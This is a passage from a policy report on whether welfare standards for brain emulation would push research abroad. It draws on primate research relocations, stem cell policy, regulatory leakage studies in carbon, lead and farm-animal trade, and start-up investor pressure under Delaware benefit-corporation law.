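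Logothetis gave up monkey research in 2015 because of protest and weak institutional support, but these don't fully explain his move to China five years later. By then Shanghai was offering new buildings, colleagues skilled in gene editing and a large supply of monkeys. He also told *Science* that the Chinese public and authorities accepted primate research far more readily. And he was 69, an age by which Max Planck directors have usually had to give up their departments. Wolfgang Baumeister, another Max Planck director, went to Shanghai in 2019. Briefly's *Why I moved my research to China from Germany* mentions mandatory retirement in his case, though it is an aggregator's summary and so a weak source. Baumeister takes three-dimensional images of molecules and cells, so rules about monkeys can hardly have driven him out.

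A weaker German welfare law would therefore probably not have kept Logothetis in Germany. He might have stayed if he had had police protection, or if his employer had waited for the verdict. The Max Planck Society drew the opposite lesson, telling the newspaper *Die Zeit* that Germany's standing as a place for research is at risk when laboratories don't meet welfare standards.

### A licence refused in Zurich

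Swiss law stopped some research on macaques. In 2006 Daniel Kiper and Kevan Martin, of the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, applied to renew their licences for experiments on the animals. Kiper wanted to implant electrodes and restrict the macaques' water while they learned new tasks. Martin wanted to inject tracer chemicals, kill the animals and study the circuits of the neocortex. Scientific American's *Swiss Primate Legislation Could End Some Brain Research* reports that the veterinary office approved both renewals, but its advisory committee objected that the expected benefits to society did not justify the burden on the animals, and the health department made the researchers stop. A colleague, Hans Scherberger, used techniques similar to Kiper's but got his licence without protest because his work might lead to prosthetic limbs.

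A Zurich court upheld the refusals in March 2008, and Switzerland's Supreme Court did the same in 2009. Martin had warned that people would leave, but he and Kiper stayed in Zurich, while Scherberger, who had his licence, moved to the German Primate Center in Göttingen. In these two projects, the rule stopped the work rather than moving it abroad.

The committee's reasoning matters for emulation research because a primate emulation would need work like tracing the circuits of the neocortex, and the benefits of that work are remote. A regulator who weighs the harm to each animal against concrete benefits within a three-year licence would probably refuse most of it, so strict and permissive countries could differ widely in what they allow, even without a new rule for emulation.

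### What drew monkey research to China

European use of monkeys was already falling. Zimmer's *As Primate Research Drops in Europe, Overseas Options Appeal* reports that the EU used nearly 10,000 in 2008 and about 6,000 in 2011. Researchers there suspected a mixture of regulation, rising costs and public disapproval. The EU's current Directive applied only from 2013, so it can't have been the whole cause, though some laboratories may have prepared for it early. The figures also include industrial testing, so the drop could also have come from drug companies needing fewer monkeys. They therefore give little indication of how much of the work moved abroad.

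Meanwhile, China was building primate laboratories. One with about 1,500 monkeys opened in Yunnan in 2011, and others followed in Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Suzhou and Guangzhou with help from central and local government. Between 2004 and 2013, the number of Chinese companies breeding macaques for laboratories rose from 10 to 34.

Cost was a large part of the attraction. In 2016 Li Xiao-Jiang, a geneticist at Emory University who had taken a second post in Beijing, said that a monkey cost $6,000 to buy and $20 a day to keep in the United States, compared with $1,000 and $5 a day in China. Over five years that comes to $42,500 for a monkey kept in the United States and about $10,100 for one kept in China. A welfare rule that added a few hundred dollars per animal would have made little difference to that gap.

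Anna Wang Roe, then at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, estimated that her team spent a quarter of its time documenting the drugs it gave its monkeys, sometimes with an entry every 15 minutes. She found this requirement very slow, though not wrong. When she proposed a neuroscience institute to Zhejiang University in 2013, the university agreed the next day, and she soon had a budget of $25 million over five years. Her case is some evidence that paperwork can lead researchers to leave even when they don't object to the standard behind it.

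Others moved only their experiments, so a count of scientists who emigrated would not include them. Grégoire Courtine, who studies spinal injuries in Switzerland, kept his laboratory there and flew to Beijing almost every month to work on monkeys at a private company. On one trip he operated and flew home the same night.

The price advantage has since gone. Peng (2026), in *China’s lab monkey prices hit Covid-era highs on new drug R&D demand*, reported that suppliers in China were quoting about US$27,000 per monkey in July 2026 and that many had no animals left to sell. Udinmwen (2026), in *US labs face a severe primate shortage as AI ramps up drug testing*, put the American price at about $26,000. But access still differs. China supplied most of the monkeys in American laboratories until February 2020, when it stopped exporting wild animals. Exports for research now need government approval,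 so someone who wants to work with Chinese monkeys has more reason to do so in China.

The American government is also withdrawing from primate research. The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has shut its primate programme, and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has approached one national primate centre about becoming a sanctuary. Funding for the national centres has been flat while China expands, according to The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026). If American researchers follow Logothetis, it may be because government support has weakened, since the welfare rules have not changed.

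### What the Shanghai centre has done since

Moving took a long time. A year after the announcement, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recruitment of Infrastructure Personnel at The International Center for Primate Brain Research* (2021) still listed openings for an electronics engineer, the head of a machine shop and physicists to run the centre's scanners. The centre planned five magnetic resonance scanners, two of them designed for experiments on monkeys and apes. In July 2021 The Economist reported that Logothetis was still packing up in Tübingen.

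*Science* reported in 2020 that the new site would house as many as 6,000 primates. *中国科学院脑科学与智能技术卓越创新中心非人灵长类研究平台* (2022), a profile of the host institute's primate facility in a Chinese journal, puts its capacity at 2,000 macaques. Henry Evrard, who led a research group in Tübingen until October 2019, now works at that address. His UCAS staff page, *Henry Evrard*, lists papers on the macaque insula, a brain region that helps sense the state of the body, and a Chinese state grant for 2023–2026 to map the insula in detail.

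The host institute, where Poo is scientific director, has gone further towards the maps that an emulation would need. In July 2025 it and a partner in Suzhou published a study of how single neurons in the macaque's prefrontal cortex connect to the rest of the brain (Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Single-Neuron Projectomes in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex Reveal Primate-Specific Connectivity Principle*, 2025). Two months later Poo launched a 25-year international project to map the brains of marmosets, macaques and humans. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025) reports that the project's members include institutions in Germany, Spain and Hungary. Political tension has kept American institutions out. The project's central facility would image tissue at a scale finer than a thousandth of a millimetre, fine enough to follow a neuron's long fibres but too coarse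 for a full connectome.

Chinese primate laboratories work under welfare rules. China has regulated laboratory animals since 1988 and issued a national standard for ethical review in 2018, though the standard is only a recommendation. In *Non-human Primate Facility*, CEBSIT commits itself to humane treatment and says that it studies paired housing and ways to reduce stress. An ethics committee approved one of its macaque studies, *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe*, which followed the NIH's guide to the care of laboratory animals.

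But laboratories can follow the same guide and treat monkeys quite differently. In *The neural origin for asymmetric coding of surface color*, a Beijing laboratory reports keeping four macaques in individual cages for five to six years, within sight and hearing of others. In *Ventral midbrain stimulation induces perceptual learning and cortical plasticity in primates*, a laboratory in Leuven, Belgium, reports housing its macaques in groups, in cages of at least 16 cubic metres with toys and foraging devices. Both cite the NIH guide, but the Belgian laboratory must also follow the EU Directive, which requires group housing for social animals, with some exceptions. Two laboratories can't represent two countries, but they illustrate that citing an international guide may reveal little about how an animal lives.

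Science reports that Chinese researchers face fewer regulatory barriers to invasive procedures on living monkeys. Poo, who chairs the mapping project, has promised that it will meet or exceed the ethical standards of every member country. If he keeps that promise, all of the project's work, including work in Shanghai, will have to meet the strictest member's standards. So far this is only a promise, and outsiders would need access to the laboratories to check whether it is kept.

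### Was it ethics dumping?

Ethics dumping means carrying out research abroad that would be refused at home on ethical grounds. PETA accused Logothetis of it and asked the *Journal of Neurophysiology* to reject any papers his group produced in China. The editor declined to reject papers based on country and said authors anywhere could submit work that met the journal's ethical criteria.

Speaking of Research (2020) called the campaign xenophobic. It argued that the term "ethics dumping" doesn't apply to Chinese animal research because that research goes through ethical approval. It cited a European Commission report whose examples of ethics dumping include research without ethical approval and the export of samples without local authorisation. It added that scientists change country for the same reasons they change university, and that no country's ethical framework is inherently better for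 animals than another's.

The first of these arguments depends on the definition used. The same reply quotes a broader European description, which covers research that European organisations conduct abroad "in a way that would not be accepted in Europe". Under that wording, approval in Shanghai doesn't settle the matter, although a Chinese institute is not a European organisation either. The last argument is too broad, because if no framework were better for animals than another, nobody could say that a rule against keeping monkeys in solitary cages had improved anything.

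PETA's charge is also incomplete, because PETA never identifies an experiment that Germany would have refused. Logothetis had been doing this kind of work legally in Tübingen. Experiments on genetically modified monkeys would be a better candidate. According to The Economist, several Chinese and Japanese laboratories kept lines of these monkeys in 2021, and no European or American laboratory did. It called such experiments "beyond the pale in many countries". Whether his move counts as ethics dumping therefore depends on what his group does with such monkeys, and neither side has presented evidence of this.

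Speaking of Research remarks in passing that scientists thwart PETA's goal when they respond to attacks in Europe by moving to countries where few people support PETA's views. This describes leakage well, although the cause was protest rather than law. If Shanghai used as many monkeys as Tübingen stopped using, the move may have spared no animals overall.

### Stem cell scientists after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any tissue of the body, and researchers obtain them by destroying embryos a few days old. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on existing lines of these cells. Scientists could still make new lines with private or state money.

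Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, became the best-known researcher to leave the United States. He announced his move to Cambridge, England, in July 2001, before Bush's decision but while the new administration was holding back funds. British law was stricter, requiring a licence for any research on human embryos, while the United States required none for privately funded work. But Britain also offered public money, and Pedersen wanted public support for his research.

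Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, a couple who studied cancer genes in mice at the US National Cancer Institute, moved to Singapore in 2006. They cited US limits on stem cell research and shrinking research budgets. They moved back to the US in 2011, to Houston, with funding from Texas. Alan Colman, who had helped to clone Dolly the sheep, moved to Singapore in 2002. He came from Britain, where the law allowed stem cell research, so presumably the job and the money drew him.

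Many who objected to Bush's policy found a way around it without leaving the country. Douglas Melton at Harvard used private funds to make 17 new cell lines and in 2004 began giving them to other researchers. That November, Californians voted to spend $3 billion of state money on stem cell research. President Obama lifted the limits on using newer lines in March 2009.

For emulation, this suggests that a government that only withholds grants may push the work to private funders more than to other countries. That could leave American laboratory mice without the protection that comes with public funding.

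### An embryo made in New York and transferred in Mexico

Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. In 2015 John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disorder that mitochondrial mutations can cause. In New York, his team moved the nuclear genes from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and fertilised it. They then took the embryo to Mexico and placed it in the mother's womb there. A boy was born in April 2016, and *New Scientist* first reported the birth in September.

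The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told clinics in 2001 that they needed its permission for techniques of this type. In December 2015 Congress barred the agency from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an embryo altered in a heritable way. The mother was already pregnant by then, so Zhang had avoided a permit requirement rather than a ban.

Zhang said that he had chosen Mexico because it had no rules. César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano, who study bioethics and law, argued in 2017 that he had in fact broken Mexican federal regulations on fertility research. If they were right, Mexico's attraction was weak enforcement. A list of the world's welfare laws would then be a poor guide to where emulation work might go, because some countries with strict laws would enforce them weakly.

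He had taken a related technique abroad before. After the FDA intervened in 2001, he and American colleagues worked with doctors in Guangzhou, where a patient became pregnant but lost the foetuses. China banned the procedure in 2003. A permissive country may tighten its rules once the work becomes known, although in this case the next attempt took place elsewhere.

In August 2017 the FDA sent Zhang a letter telling him to stop marketing the technique. The letter carried no penalty. The boy's parents declined further testing of his mitochondria unless he needed it medically, so doctors learned less from the case than they would have from a supervised trial with agreed follow-up.

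### Research that stayed

Britain has licensed embryo research since 1991. Working on a human embryo without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority is a crime, as is keeping one beyond 14 days. The authority examines each project, including whether it needs to use embryos. Researchers have mostly tolerated these rules. In 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist who trained in the United States, applied to edit genes in human embryos at the Francis Crick Institute in London. She received a licence within about five months and published the results in 2017.

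Mitochondrial treatment took longer. Parliament legalised it in 2015, the authority then approved patients one by one, and doctors in Newcastle reported eight births in July 2025. Zhang had used the treatment years earlier, but the Newcastle doctors have a programme that follows the children's health.

British rules seem a poor test of whether a prohibition drives work out, because they are strict only about procedure and let scientists do most of what they want after a delay. This suggests designing a welfare standard for emulations as a licence with conditions, which gives developers much less reason to leave than a ban.

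Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 forbids scientists to destroy embryos for research. Oliver Brüstle, who wanted to study embryonic stem cells, stayed in Bonn and in 2002 obtained permission to import them from Israel. German law allowed imports only of cell lines that already existed by a fixed date, so that German demand would not lead anyone to destroy more embryos. Without a similar cut-off, a brain emulation laboratory under a strict welfare standard could comply with that standard and still order a connectome or recordings from a country with a weaker one.

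### From monkeys and embryos to software

These histories show that researchers can move restricted work, and how they do it, but not how often it happens. Journalists wrote about Logothetis because he left, and they rarely write about scientists who comply with a new regulation. Adding Kiper, Brüstle and Niakan reduces this bias a little, but a handful of people chosen because their cases are interesting can't give us a rate.

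The early stages of emulation closely resemble the Shanghai case. They require animals, surgeons and scarce instruments, and a laboratory that moved would lose a year or two, as Logothetis did. Money and animals would probably matter more than welfare rules in the choice of location. The Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai bought 3,000 advanced brain probes when they came out, according to The Economist, and a researcher who wants to record from as many neurons as possible might go there regardless of the rules.

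Running an emulation is more like Zhang's case. He kept his clinic, staff and patients in New York and had one step of the procedure done in Mexico. An emulation company could similarly build its model at home and run the forbidden experiment on rented processors abroad. This would be easier than what Zhang did, because no embryos or people would have to travel.

Protests would probably put less pressure on emulation companies than on animal laboratories. SOKO Tierschutz had footage of a vomiting monkey. An infiltrator at an emulation company would get pictures of server racks and perhaps a log file, which would be unlikely to draw 800 protesters to a data centre. Emulation developers may therefore escape the pressure that did most to end Logothetis's work with monkeys in Tübingen, and welfare protection may depend more on formal rules.

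## How much activity moves when one place tightens its rules: statistical studies

A government deciding on a welfare standard needs to know how much work would move elsewhere, and how much can move before the standard does more harm than good.

### When leakage cancels out a rule

Let h0 be the harm that one unit of work does before the rule, where a unit might be one emulation running for a year. After the rule, a unit that stays does harm h1, and a unit that moves does harm ha in its new location. If a share m of the work moves and the total amount stays the same, the average harm per unit becomes (1 − m)h1 + m·ha. The rule reduces harm only if this is less than h0, which means that

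m < (h0 − h1)/(ha − h1)

Suppose that h0 is 10, h1 is 4 and ha is 13, so the permissive country treats emulations worse than the strict country did before its rule. The break-even share is 6/9, or two thirds. If 30 units out of 100 move, the 70 that stay cause a total harm of 280 and the 30 that leave cause 390, so total harm falls from 1,000 to 670.

Under a milder rule, less work can move abroad before total harm rises. If the rule lowered the harm at home only from 10 to 9, the break-even share would be 25 per cent, and losing the same 30 units would raise total harm to 1,020. But a milder rule also gives developers less reason to leave, so it could still turn out better. If ha is no higher than h0, leakage can't make the rule harmful, because the work that moves does no more harm than it did before.

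The total amount of work may also change. Some developers may give up a project instead of moving it, and the permissive country may end up doing more additional work than the stricter country lost to it.

| | Units at home | Units abroad | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 30 units move | 70 | 30 | 670 |
| 30 move and 20 stop | 50 | 30 | 590 |
| 30 move and the permissive country adds 40 | 70 | 70 | 1,190 |

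The permissive country might add units because an industry concentrated there attracts investors and suppliers. In this example, just over 25 extra units would cancel the gain. But only growth that the rule causes should be subtracted from the gain, and the permissive country might have expanded anyway.

Climate researchers define leakage differently, as the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. When 30 units move in the example, harm falls by 720 at home and rises by 390 abroad. A climate researcher would call this 54 per cent leakage, although only 30 per cent of the work has moved. This measure includes any expansion abroad, and a rule fails only if it exceeds 100 per cent.

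### Factories and carbon emissions

The pollution-haven hypothesis is that strict environmental rules push dirty industries into countries with weaker rules. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, tested it on American multinationals between 1966 and 1999, using differences in how heavily the Clean Air Act regulated each firm. Regulation led firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. But heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries, where pollution rules tend to be weakest. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, a 2017 review, found that strict rules affect trade and plant location, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. The effects were small compared with general trends in production.

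Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found the kind of bad case that an average can hide, in battery recycling. In 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air by a factor of ten, while Mexico kept its limit at the old American level. Lead near the affected American sites fell by 44 per cent. By the end of 2014, American exports of used batteries to Mexico had quadrupled. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243 per cent between 2008 and 2013, while similar industries shrank slightly. Among mothers living within two miles of the Mexican plants, the share of babies with low birthweight rose by 2 percentage points, from 9.5 per cent, compared with mothers slightly farther away. Among poorer mothers, who gave birth in health ministry hospitals, it rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8 per cent.

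Meeting the new American standard would have cost 14 plants about $9.6 million a year in total, or less than $700,000 each, so it didn't take an enormous cost to move the work. Recyclers could also use existing plants in Mexico and mostly had to move only the batteries, much as an emulation company would have to move only its files. Tanaka and colleagues present the case as a counterexample to the view that such effects are small and harmless, so it is weak evidence about what usually happens. It also doesn't show whether total harm rose, because nobody systematically measured airborne lead outside Mexico City.

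Carbon leakage has the largest body of research. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes that make companies hold permits for the carbon they emit. Across 25 of the studies that use economic models to predict leakage, the average prediction was 27 per cent, with a range from −8 to 90 per cent. A negative figure means that emissions elsewhere fall too, for example because cleaner technology spreads.

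Predicted leakage falls as more of the world takes part. Covering another 10 per cent of global emissions lowers the rate by almost 5 percentage points. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28 per cent to 3 per cent if China joins the European Union's effort. This suggests that an agreement on emulation wouldn't need every country if it included the few that developers would most like to move to.

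Studies of what happened after schemes began find less movement. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates of the effect on international trade and found no clear effect (0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.09). The result was similar for companies shifting emissions between their own sites. But the pooled effect on investment was 1.07, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.59. This is evidence that companies place new investment elsewhere even when trade barely changes, but it is not a leakage rate, because some of the underlying studies count things like how many subsidiaries a firm has outside the scheme. The effect on investment was stronger in industries with less money tied up in plant and machinery.

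The weak effect on trade may be due in large part to how governments designed the schemes. Early in its scheme, the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits. Umweltbundesamt's *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, also cites low carbon prices and the difficulty of relocating physical plants. The trade results are therefore a poor basis for predicting the effects of an expensive rule without such protections. Low prices don't always prevent leakage, though. Chinese pilot schemes drove investment to other regions even though their carbon prices averaged about $5 a tonne.

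Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median rate was about 3 per cent, but the mean was 14 per cent because a minority of cases had much higher rates. Small open economies and producers of basic metals were especially exposed. Another OECD working paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, used data on cement and steel plants and estimated leakage through trade at around 13 per cent. *The State of BCAs 2025* (2025), from the Canadian think tank IISD, gives an average of 13 to 25 per cent. All these averages are far below 100 per cent, so carbon rules have probably reduced total emissions even though some production moved.

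### Pigs, hens and mink

Farm-welfare rules resemble welfare standards for emulations more closely, but economists have studied their effects on trade much less. Ferguson, Wallenbeck and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of animal welfare regulations on pork trade*, examined pork trade between 13 European countries from 1991 to 2020. They recorded whether each country's rules went well beyond the EU minimum on six matters, including housing for pregnant sows, space for growing pigs and tail docking. Since 1988, for example, Sweden has required farmers to keep sows in groups for most of their pregnancy, and Britain has done so since 1999. The EU minimum, which took effect in 2013, allows individual stalls for the first four weeks of pregnancy.

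Stricter rules were associated with lower pork exports. Imports did not clearly rise, and in some estimates they fell. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that this may be because shoppers prefer domestic meat. Some pig farming may still have moved abroad. If Sweden exports less pork to Denmark, Danes may buy pork from a country with weaker rules, which would not appear in Sweden's import figures. If that country is in the EU, the common EU minimum standards limit how much worse those pigs could be treated.

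In 2015 California stopped farmers from keeping hens in small cages. Mullally and Lusk (2018) found that egg production there fell about 35 per cent below the expected level and that imports from other states made up the difference, so leakage of the lost production was close to complete. But California also applied its standard to eggs sold in the state, so hens in Iowa that supplied Californian shops needed the same space. In the formula, m was high, but ha was roughly equal to h1 for those hens, so moving production did them little or no harm. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* reports that egg prices in California rose by about 33 to 70 per cent between January 2014 and July 2015, and that some smaller producers could no longer sell there.

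The EU banned conventional battery cages from 2012. Shon Ferguson found no significant effect of cage bans on egg imports, but Ferguson's *Unconstrained trade* (2023) found that after the bans, EU countries exported more poultry equipment to countries that still allowed the cages. These exports probably included some of the cages that European farmers could no longer use. This is one way a rule could help a permissive place expand. A laboratory that closes under a welfare standard might likewise sell its microscopes abroad, and it could send its software to many buyers at once.

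Governments can also cause leakage through trade policy. Britain bans battery cages, but the trade publication Poultry News complains that the government has extended tariff-free access until at least March 2028 for Ukrainian eggs, including eggs from such cages.

Fur farming would be a useful comparison because several countries have banned it completely. England and Wales passed a ban in 2000, but Britain still allows fur imports. Economists don't seem to have produced a comparable estimate of how much production these bans moved, and one would be hard to make because fashion, disease and falling demand have also closed many mink farms.

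### Counting stem cell papers

In 2001 the United States barred federal funding for research on new lines of human embryonic stem cells. This is the best test of what happens when a government restricts research, and several teams have studied it by counting publications.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern counted the papers from the United States and elsewhere that cited 16 early stem cell papers. Other countries were catching up with American science anyway, so a falling American share would be weak evidence on its own that the policy had an effect. To allow for this, they made the same comparison for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that also took off in 1998 and faced no such limits. This design, called difference-in-differences, makes it plausible to attribute any extra fall in American stem cell papers to the policy.

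American output was about 59 per cent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below in 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they found other funding, and the number of papers with foreign co-authors fell less than the number of purely American ones. These falls are relative to output in other countries, so part of the gap may reflect researchers abroad speeding up.

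In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and found an American author on 34 per cent of them. The American share was also 34 per cent for RNA interference and about 30 per cent for other stem cell research, so the limits had no visible effect on the overall American share over the decade. Within the United States, the work became concentrated in states that paid for it, above all California. American researchers in this field also worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

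Countries that restricted the research more severely, such as Germany and Italy, fared worse. The ten countries that Vakili and colleagues class as constrained had 11 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 25 per cent of those on RNA interference and 28 per cent of those on other stem cells. We cannot tell from these shares whether the missing German and Italian work moved to other countries, which would be leakage, or was never done. Shares always add up to 100 per cent, so when one group of countries publishes less, the share of the others rises even if nobody has moved and they have published nothing extra.

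There is better evidence that the specific work the United States restricted went elsewhere. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* (Moon and Cho, 2014) separates papers on making new cell lines from papers on what the cells do and how doctors might use them. The American share of papers on making new lines fell from 25 per cent in 1998–2001 to 14 per cent in 2002–2005, while the American share of all embryonic stem cell papers rose from 22 to 30 per cent. China's and Britain's shares of papers on making new lines each rose by about 17 percentage points.

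Those percentages correspond to 2 papers out of 8 in the earlier period and 5 out of 36 in the later one, too few for the comparison between periods to mean much. A better comparison is within 2002–2005, when the United States had only 14 per cent of these papers but 30 per cent of the whole field, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. American work on new lines need not have shrunk, since other countries may have added more. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people said that American reluctance had made the field a good one to enter. A restriction can thus encourage new work abroad even if no laboratory moves.

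A regulator who looked only at total publications would have concluded that nothing had happened. A regulator measuring the effect of restricting one kind of emulation experiment would make the same mistake by counting all neuroscience, or all emulation projects.

Surveys of scientists suggest more movement than publication records do. Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* found that stem cell scientists in restrictive states were relatively mobile and strongly preferred permissive states. The survey covered 378 stem cell researchers and 1,029 other medical researchers, and Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush* reports that the stem cell researchers were 5.3 times as likely to have had a job offer from abroad. Levine's later *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) found that permissive policies also help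 to predict which countries such scientists favour. But job offers don't always lead to moves, and stem cell research was fashionable enough that employers would have been recruiting whatever the rules. The addresses on scientists' papers show at most a brief rise in moves abroad around 2003, too small to rule out chance.

### Standards that spread upward

Strict standards sometimes spread to other places. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's rules on car exhaust. Federal law let California set tighter limits than the rest of the country, and carmakers did not want to lose so many buyers. Having built cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist a tighter national standard, and in 1990 Congress tightened the federal limits to roughly California's level. The effect depends on a large, rich market where voters want strict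 rules. It is stronger if local firms gain when their competitors have to meet the same standard, and if the places involved trade heavily or share institutions that can adopt the standard for everyone.

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, makes a similar argument about the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), and sets out five conditions. The market must be large. Its officials must have the expertise and powers to enforce their rules, and they must want strict ones. The rules must govern something that can't easily leave, such as sales to European consumers, who won't move away because the rules are strict. Finally, companies must find it cheaper to meet one standard everywhere than to run separate operations for strict and lax markets. When these conditions hold, companies apply the EU's rule worldwide without other governments requiring it, though some governments later adopt it too.

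Vogel and Bradford argue mainly from cases, which have the same selection problem as the stories of scientists who moved. Some statistical evidence supports them. One study in the review by Chen and colleagues found that firms covered by carbon trading schemes in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also cut emissions at sites outside the schemes. Hemmerlé and colleagues found that policies supporting clean technology tend to lower the carbon intensity of imports. American egg rules have spread too. Food Safety News' *Challenges to growing animal welfare restrictions found largely unsuccessful* (2023) describes a government study that counted ten states with minimum space rules for hens and projected that bans on selling non-compliant eggs would cover nearly a quarter of the US population by 2026.

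Emulation meets some of Bradford's conditions. The EU has a large market and the officials to regulate it, and it might come to want strict rules. But a rule on research would govern laboratories and computers, which can leave the EU, rather than consumers. Developers could also run emulations under different standards in different countries, perhaps by changing a setting. That would be harder if the protection were part of the model. A developer that had left out the pain system to satisfy European law would have to build and test a second model that included it, and might decide not to.

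### What changes when the activity is software

Most of these studies measure factories or farms, which are expensive to move. An emulation running on rented processors is cheap to move, so leakage at that stage would probably be higher than the trade studies suggest. The investment results are consistent with this, since industries with less money tied up in plant moved more. Recording from live animals is more like farming, so the studies apply better to that stage.

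A shortage of trained staff should reduce leakage, because a permissive country can't quickly train replacements for those who don't move there. But the shortage limits only work that staff must do in person, and they can run an emulation abroad without leaving their own country.

Brain emulation work is somewhat harder to move out of a country whose laboratories keep their connectomes and recordings private. Once a laboratory publishes its data, as fly researchers have done, researchers in any country can use them.

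Leakage also depends on whether rivals elsewhere can replace the lost activity. When one country makes less steel or pork, established producers in other countries can sell more within months. Emulation has few such producers, so for now a restricted project is more likely to stop than to reappear abroad. This limit on leakage will weaken as more groups learn the methods.

These estimates could be too low or too high for emulation, depending on how much the rule costs companies. Carbon prices were mostly low, and many companies received free permits, so figures from those schemes would understate leakage from a ban on a valuable experiment. They might overstate leakage from a rule that costs very little to follow, such as saving an emulation's final state. In the pork results, leakage may have been limited partly because some shoppers choose domestic meat. A company buying the results of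 an emulation experiment would probably care less about where it took place, which would raise leakage.

Copying affects total harm more than it affects the share of work that moves. A farmer who buys second-hand cages still has to buy and feed hens, but a developer can run a thousand copies of one emulation for the price of the processors. Harm abroad could therefore grow much faster than the amount of work that left, and m alone would understate it.

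The movement of emulation work would also be harder to measure. Tanaka and colleagues could count batteries because customs officials record them at the border, but nobody records a model file sent to a foreign server. Future estimates for emulation are therefore likely to be too low unless developers report where they run their models. A government planning a welfare standard could start collecting those reports a year or two before the standard takes effect to get a baseline.

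## How private brain-technology companies behave under investor pressure

A developer can drop a welfare measure without leaving the country, and may do so because its investors want results sooner. Some people trying to emulate brains now work for companies that depend on such investors.

### What a delay costs a start-up

A young company rarely has enough money to finish what it set out to do. Venture investors buy shares in such companies to fund a period of work, often 18 to 24 months, and the results are reviewed before anyone invests more. Some contracts withhold part of the money until the company reaches a specified milestone. Most don't, but a company with no results when its money runs out will struggle to raise more.

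Suppose a company has raised $3.5 million and spends $200,000 a month (an invented figure). It has 17.5 months to produce something impressive. A welfare measure that costs $20,000 in computing shortens that time by three days. A review that delays the work by three months costs $600,000 in salaries and rent, about a sixth of the money raised, even if the review is free.

So investor pressure will probably make companies most reluctant to adopt welfare measures that take time. A start-up might willingly save the final states of its emulations but refuse to wait for an ethics committee to decide whether it may run them. A government that wants start-ups to comply should probably consider how quickly its officials answer applications as well as what they require.

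Welfare measures also earn a company nothing unless customers, staff or a regulator insist on them. When none of them do, an employee who proposes a welfare measure is asking colleagues to risk their next funding round to benefit a mouse or an emulation.

### What a public benefit corporation may do

Eon Systems, the company behind the fruit fly video, gives its full name as Eon Systems PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Many American states allow similar companies. The rules below are Delaware's. They apply to Eon if it incorporated there, as most venture-backed companies do.

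Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can treat laboratory animals well if they believe this serves the company in the long run, and judges seldom second-guess their business decisions. But directors may not pursue another goal at the stockholders' expense. In a 2010 case about the website Craigslist, a judge cancelled a takeover defence that the controlling stockholders had justified as protecting the site's public-service culture.

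A public benefit corporation must name at least one specific benefit in its charter. Its directors have to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The directors could postpone a product to keep emulations from suffering, and admit that this would cost stockholders money.

The law permits them to do this but hardly obliges them to. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty (in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less). Under the statute, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. Judges will accept any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. The company must report on its progress to stockholders at least every two years, but it needn't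 publish the report. The board and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can rewrite the company's purpose.

No one will therefore enforce a benefit corporation's promises to an emulated mouse unless a stockholder cares enough to do it. A welfare charity could become that stockholder. In a company worth $20 million, 2 per cent of the shares would cost $400,000, which some charities could afford. But the company would have to agree to sell, and later funding rounds would shrink the charity's share unless it kept buying.

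### Eon Systems

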